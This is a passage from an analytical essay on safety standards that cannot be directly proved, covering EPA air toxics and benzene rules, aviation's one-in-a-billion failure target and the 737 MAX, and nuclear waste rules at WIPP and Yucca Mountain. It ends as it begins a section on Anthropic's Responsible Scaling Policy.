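The ruling split the decision into two steps. The administrator must first decide, based only on health, what level of emissions is "safe", meaning that the remaining risk is acceptable "in the world in which we live". If no level is acceptable, the limit must be zero. The administrator then sets the limit at or below the safe level, to leave an ample margin for what scientists do not know. In this second step, he may also consider cost and technology.

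Bork was sceptical of the risk estimates that this procedure would need. He wrote that straight-line extrapolation from high doses shows some risk at every dose "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because of any knowledge", but he let the EPA decide how much weight to give the estimates. Later that year, the same court held the FDA to the Delaney Clause, but that clause did not let officials use "judgment" about the dose.

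### The benzene numbers

The EPA put figures on the two steps in its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), usually called the benzene rule. For the "safe" level, the agency estimates the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person, assuming that this person breathes the maximum concentration near a plant all day, every day, for 70 years. It presumes that a risk no higher than about one in 10,000 is acceptable. For the margin of safety, it tries to bring the risk down to one in a million or lower for as many people as possible, taking cost into account.

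The agency chose both numbers by judgment, not from laboratory results. It had surveyed the risks of death people face, which ranged from one in ten to one in ten million over a lifetime, and concluded that no single factor could define an acceptable risk. It had also asked for comments on simpler rules, such as a flat cap of one cancer case a year, and decided that each left out too much. It admitted that the risk estimates were far less certain than the fixed numbers they were compared with, so it treated one in 10,000 as a benchmark that other evidence could override.

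The change allowed the EPA to leave alone plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, two chemicals used in plastics, whereas a zero-emissions rule would have required it to act. State rules had already cut the plants' benzene emissions by at least 98%. The EPA put the highest individual risk of cancer from the remaining emissions at two in 100,000, and expected one case nationwide every 300 years. More controls would have cost about $200,000 a year and removed less than 1% of the remaining emissions. If risk falls in proportion to emissions, that is at least $6 billion for each cancer prevented.

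The agency calculated that, across all the benzene sources in the rule, more than 99% of people living within 50 kilometres would face a risk of one in a million or less. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the agency expected the final rules to cut emissions by 20,000 tons within two years.

### What Congress did in 1990

A year later Congress replaced most of this. It listed 189 pollutants in the law itself, so the EPA no longer had to justify listing each one, and told the agency to regulate by type of plant. New large plants must control emissions as well as the best similar plant. Existing large plants must do at least as well as the average of the cleanest 12% of their type, or of the cleanest five if the country has fewer than 30. Smaller sources usually face less strict rules.

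An inspector can check compliance with such a limit by measuring what comes out of a chimney, and nobody needs to know how trace amounts of the pollutant affect the lungs.

Congress kept the older "ample margin of safety" test for a later review. Within eight years of setting limits for large plants, the EPA must assess the remaining risk and tighten the limits if the test requires it. The agency still uses the benzene figures to make this judgment. It does the health review only once for each set of limits, but it must check at least every eight years whether better controls have become available.

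The 1990 law changed the default for pollutants that scientists still disagreed about. Under the 1970 law, a pollutant went unregulated while scientists argued over whether to list it, and once it was listed, their uncertainty became a reason to ban it. The 1990 law requires plants to install good controls without waiting for scientists to agree.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the EPA has since issued final limits for more than 230 types of source, including oil refineries, chemical plants and steel mills. This is a very large increase in output, although the earlier figure counted pollutants, the new one counts industries, and neither measures health. About two decades on, the Center for Public Integrity's *Why Americans still breathe known hazards decades after clean air law* found that the pollutants persisted in hundreds of communities, and blamed "bureaucratic dawdling,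 industry resistance, legal maneuvering, limited resources and politics".

Measurable limits can also be repealed. In 2025 Congress struck down a rule that kept large emitters of seven long-lasting pollutants under the strict limits even after they had cut their emissions. In February 2026 the EPA repealed tighter limits it had adopted in 2024 for coal-fired power stations. It expected the repeal to save the industry hundreds of millions of dollars and to increase mercury emissions. Cost and a change of government, not a lack of proof, explain these reversals rather well.

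### Two arguments that strictness backfires

John Dwyer, a law professor, used section 112 as his main example in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). He called laws like it "more symbolic than functional". In Giovinazzo's summary, Congress set the lofty goal of a risk-free environment without explaining how to reach it. Legislators could take credit for refusing to trade lives for money, while the agency and the courts had to decide how to balance the two.

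The drafting history fits this in part. The House gave up language that would have let the EPA consider cost, the Senate gave up language that would have prevented it, and the final text did not settle the question. But Congress also removed the ban and put in the administrator's judgment, which is odd if the aim was a grand promise. The symbol also had some practical use. Graham credits the early limits largely to persistent lawsuits by environmental groups, and a vaguer law would have given them less to sue over.

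John Mendeloff, a policy analyst, made a broader claim about the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work. He argued in a 1981 article, *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, that an agency that regulates very strictly will regulate very little, and he made the case again in a 1988 book, *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation*. Strict rules need more evidence to survive in court and at the White House, and they give industry more reason to fight, so each one takes longer. People who expect every new rule to be too strict also come to prefer none at all.

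He compares one rule that cuts exposure to a chemical by 95% with five rules that each cut exposure to a different chemical by 50%. If each chemical would otherwise kill 100 workers and deaths fall in proportion to exposure, the single rule saves 95 lives and the five rules save 250. The five rules would probably also cost less per life saved, because the last few percent of exposure are usually the most expensive to remove.

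Mendeloff's evidence is suggestive. By 1981 OSHA had regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding, while more than 30 recommendations from the government's research institute were waiting. Estimates of the cost of preventing one cancer death ran from under $200,000 for OSHA's asbestos rule to about $20 million for its arsenic rule. Industry had challenged every major OSHA rule in court except the 1977 limit on acrylonitrile, which was less strict than was technically possible. But that is only one case, and Mendeloff concedes a "much weaker empirical case" for the claim that strictness had deprived the public of substantial health benefits. He also lists other causes of the delay, including the troubles of a new agency and a shortage of good staff.

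### Resources, lawsuits and the White House

Those other causes could also explain much of what happened under section 112. Graham estimates that the EPA, with its budget, needed at least two years to propose limits and another year to finish them. On that estimate, the agency would have missed the 360-day deadline however it interpreted "ample margin". From 1981 the White House budget office also reviewed the agency's rules. Anne Gorsuch, who ran the EPA for President Reagan from March 1981 until early 1983, listed no pollutants and neither proposed nor finished any limits under the section.

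But the record was poor before she arrived. Under President Carter, whose officials were much friendlier to regulation, the EPA listed three pollutants, proposed limits for one and finished none. Five administrators with different politics ran the programme up to 1985, and Graham judges that all of them ran it ineffectively. White House resistance can explain the worst years but hardly the whole period. (The EPA helped to fund Graham's study, which may have made him kinder to its staff than to Congress.)

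Industry lawsuits explain OSHA's delays better than they explain the EPA's delays under section 112. The suits that shaped the air programme came mostly from environmental groups demanding faster or stricter action. Courts ordered the EPA to act on asbestos, arsenic and radionuclides, and the agency took staff off other pollutants to comply. Industry had other ways to delay regulation, such as asking for another round of scientific review.

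The law's strict wording doesn't fully explain the delay either. From 1975 onwards the EPA claimed that the law let it settle for the best available technology. If it believed this, it had no reason to fear having to impose a ban, yet it took seven years to produce its first limits for benzene. Officials may have been afraid of losing in court, which the vinyl chloride case shows was reasonable, or they may have been unable to agree on what they wanted. Winters (2013), in *False Certainty*, cites a 1988 book, co-written by Graham, that describes the EPA as practically paralysed over benzene in the 1980s by internal arguments about what counted as a "significant risk" and whether controls were worth their cost. Those arguments were partly about money, but they also arose because the statute had never specified how much risk was too much.

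The 1990 change in the law is a messy natural experiment. The agency and many of the industries stayed the same, but Congress changed the basis of the limits, wrote the list itself and altered the deadlines all at once, so the jump in output cannot be traced to any one of these changes. The 1987 ruling would have been a cleaner test, because it removed the threat of a compulsory ban and left the rest of the law alone, but Congress replaced the system three years later.

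The evidence that the law's strictness did harm is strongest for the listing stage, where the record includes dates, a plausible motive and admissions from staff. The record does not show whether the years of delay after a listing were due to an unworkable standard or an underfunded agency.

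## Aircraft systems and the one-in-a-billion failure rate

US rules for large passenger aircraft require a "catastrophic" system failure, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as about one failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will not certify a design until the manufacturer has shown that it meets this rule. No test could confirm such a low rate before an aircraft enters service, yet the figure has not changed since the 1960s.

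### Where the figure comes from

British regulators worked it out for the supersonic airliner Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance on the rule, retraces their reasoning. Severe accidents were happening about once in every million flight hours, and the regulators roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the risk of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in no more than 100 ways, and gave each an equal share:

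10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the same number another way. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, logs about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and each occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet will have about one catastrophic failure in its lifetime, on average.

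Modern fleets are much larger. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) puts the chance of one particular failure of this kind at about one in ten for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If all 100 failures occurred at exactly the maximum permitted rate, that fleet would suffer about nine catastrophes. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because airlines' safety record in service has been acceptable.

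### Multiplying small numbers

Showing a failure rate no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand.

Manufacturers instead break the problem into parts they can measure. They list the ways each function could fail and rate how bad the result would be. For the worst failures, they usually draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the catastrophe and works down through every combination of smaller failures that could cause it. They get the probabilities from data on individual components.

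Suppose a catastrophe requires both a hidden fault, which is present a thousandth of the time, and the breakdown of a second component, which happens once in a million hours. Multiplying the two figures gives a catastrophe rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers can check both the 10⁻³ and the 10⁻⁶ with ordinary tests and maintenance records.

The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. A fire, a leak, or a fault in a shared power supply or sensor could disable both components at once. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. With narrow exceptions, it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely. The agency also warns that component data are seldom precise and that a calculation alone is generally not enough.

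### Why the method fails for software

Software fails because of mistakes in its design, not because it wears out. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so running it on a second computer does not protect against them.

That leaves testing the program as a whole. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an assessor with no prior opinion could conclude from a clean test. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

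*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand, and about one chance in a million of running for a billion. Even after a billion hours without failure, it would have only an even chance of running for a second billion. An assessor who starts with good reasons for confidence can justify better odds, but most of the final confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

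NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

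They then examined two possible shortcuts. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need that chance to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the fitted trend held, programmers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time needed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

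The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that gives a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone.

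Butler and Finelli also showed how a long test could mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. Researchers who then assumed the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence. If a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, an observer with no other information should still put the chance that the next will fail at one in twelve. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough. Some complex products, including American telephone exchanges, have proved extremely reliable, but their makers could establish this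 only after years of use.

### Software standards without a failure rate

Regulators responded by leaving the number out. The main guidelines for aircraft software, DO-178, date from 1982, and the current edition, DO-178C, from 2012. A committee drawn from industry and government writes them. They set out what developers must do, with more requirements for software whose failure would be worse. Rushby counts the requirements in the 1992 edition, DO-178B, which DO-178C mostly supplements:

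| Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate allowed per flight hour | Software level | Development objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
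| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | About 10⁻³ | D | 28 |

The objectives cover plans, reviews, tests and records that trace each requirement to the finished code. People outside the development team must do some of this work. At level A, engineers must write tests from the requirements alone, then show that those tests thoroughly exercise the program's branching decisions. This check can expose code that no requirement called for.

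Rushby points out a puzzle. The limits in the table are failure rates, but the objectives are all about whether the code is correct. Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures per hour? His answer is to treat the evidence as raising the chance that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. Leaving out some technicalities:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

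British nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and test it to limit the probability that it will fail. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so safety depends entirely on the probability that the software is imperfect. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any airliner crash to software, but it had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several lesser incidents. From these he guessed that the real failure rate of recent software was around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, at least a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures. He thought the certification process worked rather well, but that nobody knew exactly how well or why it worked.

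### Replies to the 1993 papers

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt became whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers were correct. Requirements had also grown stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for its counterpart twenty years before.

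Some later work is more hopeful about particular cases. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that engineers can measure software reliability meaningfully in at least one case, though probably not in all. Correlated tests remain a problem because they can reduce an assessor's confidence even when the software passes them. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), a cautious assessor's confidence rises at first, peaks, and then falls towards zero as the software passes more tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds that passing more tests cannot reduce confidence if the assessor has real grounds for thinking the software is simple enough to be free of faults.

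Another approach is to collect the evidence during use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method in which developers release self-driving cars in stages, limiting the risk at first while safe driving adds to the evidence that future driving will be safe. This suits cases where a small early fleet can cause only limited harm.

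Critics disagree about what regulators should do with targets that nobody can demonstrate. Ladkin (2005) would give up claims that systems meet such targets. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that regulators could openly set less strict requirements for some systems, at least while those systems are new, and defend them as a political choice about acceptable risk. They complain that others have used their argument to defend the existing practice, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators were right not to ask for a demonstration.

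### Honest translation or quiet reinterpretation?

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini unkindly summarized the official position as requiring a very low failure probability but accepting that, since nobody could prove a system met it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some colleagues called this a caricature.

The drafters admitted the problem, so this is not quiet reinterpretation as defined here. According to the guidelines, the committee looked for ways to estimate the probability of software errors, found none that deserved enough confidence, and therefore set no numerical requirement. The FAA likewise describes its numbers as aids to engineering judgment that cannot replace that judgment or determine compliance on their own.

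The translation is mostly sound for hardware, since the fault tree connects the billion-hour figure to things people have measured. The guidelines for software are explicit about what they leave out, but nobody has shown that following them achieves the goal. Littlewood and Strigini object that if the limit came from an analysis of the risk to passengers, it should cover failures from every cause, including design mistakes. Someone who hears that an aircraft "meets 10⁻⁹" could easily assume that the figure covers all of these failures.

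The history counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, because a standard that tests cannot confirm, and that stops activity by default when proof is missing, has lasted about sixty years. Vertical's *understanding aircraft system safety assessments* reports that European regulators even plan to extend the one-in-a-billion figure to air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. But manufacturers never had to prove the rate by experiment, because regulators told them what other evidence they would accept. The FDA could not do this under the Delaney Clause, and had to find exceptions.

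### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 with new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns and later modified it for low-speed flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined the system. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes MCAS as growing from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one.

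MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2019) reports that in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS acted on faulty data from that sensor and repeatedly forced two aircraft into dives. The crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing's safety argument went wrong when it classified the hazard, so engineers could do every later calculation correctly and still approve a dangerous aircraft. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. A major failure is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures does not apply to it. If Boeing had assumed that pilots might not cope, the same event would have counted as catastrophic, and a design that depended on one sensor would have been unacceptable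 however reliable the sensor was.

The argument included no failure rate for pilots that could have exposed the error. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew mistakes. Its guidance allows the analysis to assume that pilots will respond successfully if they should recognise the warning and the response does not overload them. Specialists are supposed to check this assumption, with simulators if necessary. But a faulty sensor can set off several alarms at once, and the review panel questioned whether certification took enough account of that or of the pilots' surprise. The panel also found the FAA's guidance on pilot reaction times out of date.

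Other safeguards were weak. According to Reuters, the panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing submitted. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the FAA assigned too few specialists and that there were signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who approved designs on the agency's behalf. The MAX was a revision of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the rules for revised designs required a new review only of the parts that had changed and the areas they affected. That process worked for separate changes but not for their combined effect.

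The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. Its later review, FAA (2021), lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the nose rises too far. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly. The FAA did so in its 2024 guidance, where it also warned manufacturers not to rely on the crew in place of proper design. The 10⁻⁹ figure stayed the same, which is reasonable because the mistake was in deciding which failures it applied to.

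### What AI developers lack

The standard stayed credible because airliners had a good safety record. The review panel noted that airlines worldwide had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Rushby attributes the record partly to the guidelines and partly to the industry around them. Investigators study every accident and publish the causes, and regulators use the findings to revise their standards. Airliners resemble one another, and new generations arrive ten or twenty years apart. A few experienced companies build them under outside supervision. That supervision failed with the MAX, but regulators were still able to ground the aircraft and make Boeing change it.

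AI developers have only part of this evidence. Their models quickly build up a large record of use, which is good evidence about common harms but much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, especially those that only a more capable successor could cause. Successors arrive within months and may have abilities that nobody deliberately designed, so a new model's similarity to the last one is weaker evidence of safety than it is for an airliner.

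AI also has weaker safety institutions than aviation. A frontier model doesn't need a regulator's certification before its release in the United States or Europe, and AI has no established counterpart to the independent boards that investigate air crashes. Developers could build these institutions faster than they could accumulate decades of service experience.

Some of the method would still not transfer to AI. A neural network cannot be divided into components with known failure rates. A developer can add several safeguards, but one attack may defeat them all, just as a single fire can disable two backup systems. The FAA's analysis also excludes sabotage and other deliberate acts, but many of the catastrophes AI companies promise to prevent begin with someone trying to cause them.

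## Nuclear waste and the choice of "reasonable expectation"

Nuclear waste regulators have no record comparable to aviation's decades of safe flying, because the waste stays dangerous for far longer than anyone has run a burial site. Since the 1980s, the US has planned to bury the waste deep in stable rock. In its 1985 safety rule for such sites, the EPA stated that nobody could prove a site would work.

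The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) illustrates the timescale with iodine-129, a substance in spent reactor fuel that takes 17 million years to lose half its radioactivity. Recorded human history covers about 5,000 years. The main danger is water, which can corrode the containers, dissolve the waste and carry it into wells. Engineers can measure corrosion over a few years and extrapolate to thousands, but they cannot count failures over many trials, as the rule of three requires, because each site is a single trial that will outlast everyone now alive.

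In 1995 a National Academy of Sciences committee judged that scientists could assess the geology of Yucca Mountain, a proposed waste site in Nevada, over about a million years, but could extrapolate human activity for only decades, or at most a few hundred years.

### The 1985 rule

The rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *40 CFR Part 191* (2011), limits the total radioactivity that may escape in the 10,000 years after disposal. The limits rise with the amount of waste the site holds. For plutonium from weapons production, the limit is 100 curies (a unit of radioactivity) for every million curies of long-lived waste of that kind. A site must have less than one chance in ten of exceeding the limits, and less than one chance in 1,000 of exceeding ten times the limits.

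The EPA's rule requires a "reasonable expectation" that a site will meet those odds, based on the record before the agency that makes the decision. It doesn't require proof because, the EPA wrote, proof of a site's future performance over such long periods is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word."

The same rule uses "reasonable assurance" for the years when workers are still handling and storing the waste. In that period the annual dose to any member of the public must stay below 25 millirems to the whole body. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose; the average American receives about 300 a year from natural sources.)

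The EPA also added precautions that do not depend on a forecast. For sites that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not license, the rule requires permanent warning markers, both natural and engineered barriers, and a design that keeps most of the waste removable for a reasonable time. Analysts may not assume that guards and maintenance will protect the site for more than 100 years.

### How a performance assessment works

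The evidence for a reasonable expectation comes from a performance assessment, a computer analysis of what might happen to the site. Analysts first list the events and processes that could release waste, such as earthquakes, a wetter climate or someone drilling for oil. They group these into scenarios and estimate how likely each one is. For each scenario they run many simulations, drawing uncertain quantities such as corrosion rates from a range of plausible values. They then combine the results into a single distribution of releases and compare it with the limits.

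Suppose that drilling is the only thing that matters at a site, and that the simulations give these invented results:

| Scenario over 10,000 years | Probability | Chance of exceeding the limit | Chance of exceeding it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody drills into the waste | 80% | 1% | 0 |
| One borehole | 15% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Two or more boreholes | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The overall chance of exceeding the limit is

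0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.043

The chance of exceeding it tenfold is

0.15 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00065

Both figures are low enough, so the site passes. Suppose instead that the chance of two or more boreholes doubles to 10% and the chance of no drilling falls to 75%. The second figure then rises to 0.00115 and the site fails, although the rock and the waste are the same.

No experiment can determine how often people will drill in the year 7000. For the New Mexico site, the EPA told analysts to assume that deep drilling would continue at the average rate of the previous century. Under its later rule for Yucca Mountain, analysts likewise hold society, technology and human biology constant while letting the climate and geology vary. These conventions are sensible, but they make a finding of safety conditional on the model being right and on people continuing to behave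 roughly as they do now.

### Two agencies and two phrases

In 1992 Congress told the EPA to write a separate rule for Yucca Mountain, for the NRC to apply when deciding whether to license the site. In 1999 the EPA proposed using "reasonable expectation" again, and the NRC's staff objected.

The NRC licenses reactors if it has "reasonable assurance" that the public will be adequately protected. Auditors define reasonable assurance by the risk of giving a wrong opinion, but the NRC treats it as a judgment with no fixed probability. In its letter to the EPA, the NRC (1999) argued that the test was flexible enough for very uncertain data and pointed out that the Supreme Court had approved it in 1961. The staff also thought the EPA should not tell another agency how to make its licensing decisions.

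The agencies also disagreed about the dose limit. The EPA wanted 15 millirems a year, which by the NRC's calculation carries an annual risk of fatal cancer of nine in a million. The NRC's staff preferred 25. They thought the lower limit would bring little or no health benefit, and warned that the models' weaknesses become more pronounced as the limit gets smaller. A stricter limit would therefore have required stronger evidence even if the wording stayed the same.

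In 2001 the EPA kept its limit and the phrase "reasonable expectation", but said that the NRC could use its own test. The NRC adopted the EPA's phrase anyway for the period after the site closes. It kept "reasonable assurance" for the years before closure, as the NRC (2003) later confirmed. When Nevada challenged the new phrase in court, the NRC's lawyers replied that the two phrases were "virtually indistinguishable". Nevada welcomed the concession, and the D.C. Circuit never had to rule on the challenge.

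### Does the softer phrase permit weaker evidence?

The State of Nevada warned in 1999 that the new phrase, "reasonable expectation", might imply "less rigorous 'proof'". Another commenter said it defied common sense to set a less stringent test for a facility whose future was more uncertain than a reactor's. The EPA had invited this criticism by describing the phrase in its own draft as "less stringent" than the reactor test.

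In *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001), the EPA replied to public comments that it had meant something narrower. Reactor operators can check predictions against experience within decades and correct what goes wrong. Nobody can do that for a sealed repository, but the science behind the forecast should be just as rigorous. The final definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations (*40 C.F.R. § 197.14*), forbids analysts to leave out an important factor simply because it is hard to measure. The EPA added that they should not substitute expert opinion for feasible field studies just to save time or money.

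The agency also worried about excessive pessimism. In a 1998 assessment of Yucca Mountain, the Energy Department assumed that all the water seeping into a tunnel would touch the waste containers, although the containers were only a third as wide as the tunnel. This overstated the water reaching them by at least a factor of three, so they failed too early in the model. A seemingly cautious assumption like this can make a very unlikely future look like the expected one. It also makes it hard to tell whether pessimism in one part of the model compensates for something missing from another.

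This addresses the complaint about careless science better than the complaint about confidence. The EPA required only that the mean of the simulated doses stay within the limit, without specifying how sure the NRC had to be. If 95 of 100 equally likely futures give a dose of 1 millirem and the other five give 200, the mean is about 11 millirems. The site would then pass a limit of 15, even though the dose in one future in twenty is about 13 times that limit. The five high doses do at least raise the mean, whereas they would not affect the median. For the New Mexico site, where the EPA itself made the decision, it had also set statistical confidence requirements and rules on peer review.

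The NRC made the overall model even more important by dropping, for Yucca Mountain, its older minimum standards for separate parts of a repository. Nevada complained that this made the legal requirement for multiple barriers ineffective. The NRC answered that estimates for each part had much the same uncertainties as the estimate for the whole, and the court accepted this.

### The New Mexico site

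The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) lies about 650 metres underground in a bed of salt near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It takes plutonium-contaminated tools, clothing and sludge from weapons production, but not spent reactor fuel. The salt slowly creeps inward and should eventually close around the waste. The surrounding area has oil, gas and potash, so drilling is a major concern in the safety analysis. The 1985 rule advises against such sites unless their advantages make up for the risk.

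The EPA certified WIPP in May 1998, and the first waste arrived in March 1999. Every five years, the Energy Department, which runs WIPP, must show that the site still complies. The EPA renewed its approval in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022.

On 14 February 2014, a waste drum burst in the underground repository. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed it with nitrate salts and an organic cat litter, which can heat up and react when combined. Plutonium and americium got into the ventilation system, and a small amount reached the surface. About twenty workers had low-level internal contamination. Estimated doses to the public were far below the legal limits, but the repository accepted no waste for almost three years.

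The 2014 accident is very weak evidence about whether the salt will contain the waste for 10,000 years. That period begins only after workers fill and seal the shafts, and the radioactivity escaped through ventilation that will no longer exist by then. The long-term analysis also does not rely on the drums staying intact. For the same reason, the fifteen years without a release before the accident were not evidence that the long-term forecast was right.

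The accident does weaken confidence in the people and records behind the forecast. The site's operators unknowingly accepted a drum that could burst. A performance assessment also depends on an accurate account of what is in the waste, and on analysts thinking of every important way it could escape. Operators could find and correct the mistake in 2014 because the site was still open, but a similar mistake in the long-term model might go unnoticed for centuries.

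### Yucca Mountain

Congress originally planned to compare several sites for spent fuel and other highly radioactive waste, but in 1987 it ordered the Energy Department to study only Yucca Mountain. In 1992 it exempted the site from the 1985 rule, partly because radioactive carbon dioxide might escape through the dry rock and break the release limits, although the dose to any one person would have been tiny. The concern was that the site might measurably fail a limit, rather than that nobody could test whether it met one.

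For the first 10,000 years, the EPA's 2001 replacement capped the dose to a hypothetical neighbour about 18 kilometres to the south at 15 millirems a year. The Energy Department had to calculate the highest dose after that, but the standard set no limit on it.

The Academy's committee had recommended judging the site at the time of greatest risk, which might be hundreds of thousands of years in the future. It found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years and noted that this limit made compliance "rather easy". The EPA replied that computers could calculate results for such distant times, but that this didn't make the results reliable enough for regulation. The Energy Department called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

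In July 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period because Congress had required a rule "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's advice, and the EPA had adopted a cut-off that the Academy had expressly rejected. The judges did not decide whether million-year forecasts were reliable. In *EPA won't appeal radiation standard*, the Las Vegas Sun reported that critics thought the Energy Department could never meet a standard covering a longer period.

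The EPA responded with *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), which kept the limit of 15 millirems for the first 10,000 years and set a limit of 100 millirems from then until a million years. The agency had first proposed 350 millirems for the later period. By the NRC's conversion, 100 millirems carries an annual risk of fatal cancer of about 60 in a million. The new standard covered a period 100 times as long, but it allowed distant generations almost seven times the dose permitted in the first 10,000 years. The EPA set this higher limit openly, after a public comment period.

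The longer standard did not stop the project. The Energy Department applied for a licence in June 2008, with forecasts well below both limits. President Obama and Harry Reid of Nevada, the Senate majority leader, had both campaigned against the site. In 2010 the department tried to withdraw its application because it said the site was not a workable option. It did not say the site was unsafe. Congress stopped funding the work, and the NRC suspended its review in 2011. A court later ordered the NRC to resume the review with the money it had left.

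The NRC's staff finished their evaluation in January 2015. They found that the design met the requirements for the period after closure, including the million-year limit. They did not recommend allowing construction, mainly because the government had not secured the necessary land and water rights. Nevada had raised hundreds of objections to the application, but the hearings that would have tested them never took place. As of 2025 the site held no waste, the licensing case remained suspended, and the law still named Yucca Mountain as the only candidate.

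### What the wording secured

The EPA was open about the limits of proof, and a federal appeals court upheld its "reasonable expectation" standard in 1987, although it sent other parts of the 1985 rule back to the agency. The standard let officials approve WIPP without claiming to know the future, whereas the FDA had to report "no residue" when chemists could find one. The 10,000-year cut-off failed in court. It had made the evidence easier to supply by leaving out the period when the danger might be greatest.

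Nevada had never agreed to take the waste, and the phrase "reasonable expectation" did not persuade the state. Many people around Carlsbad had wanted WIPP and the jobs that came with it. Regulators used the same phrase for both sites, but only WIPP opened, so the wording cannot explain the difference.

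## Anthropic's promise to detect dangerous capabilities in time

Like the EPA with nuclear waste, Anthropic (2023) admitted the limits of proof from the start, conceding that nobody could "truly upper-bound" a model's abilities. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it instead promised to test its models often enough, and with a wide enough margin, to notice a dangerous ability before it fully developed. By the end of 2026, the company had replaced almost every part of that promise.

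### The 2023 design

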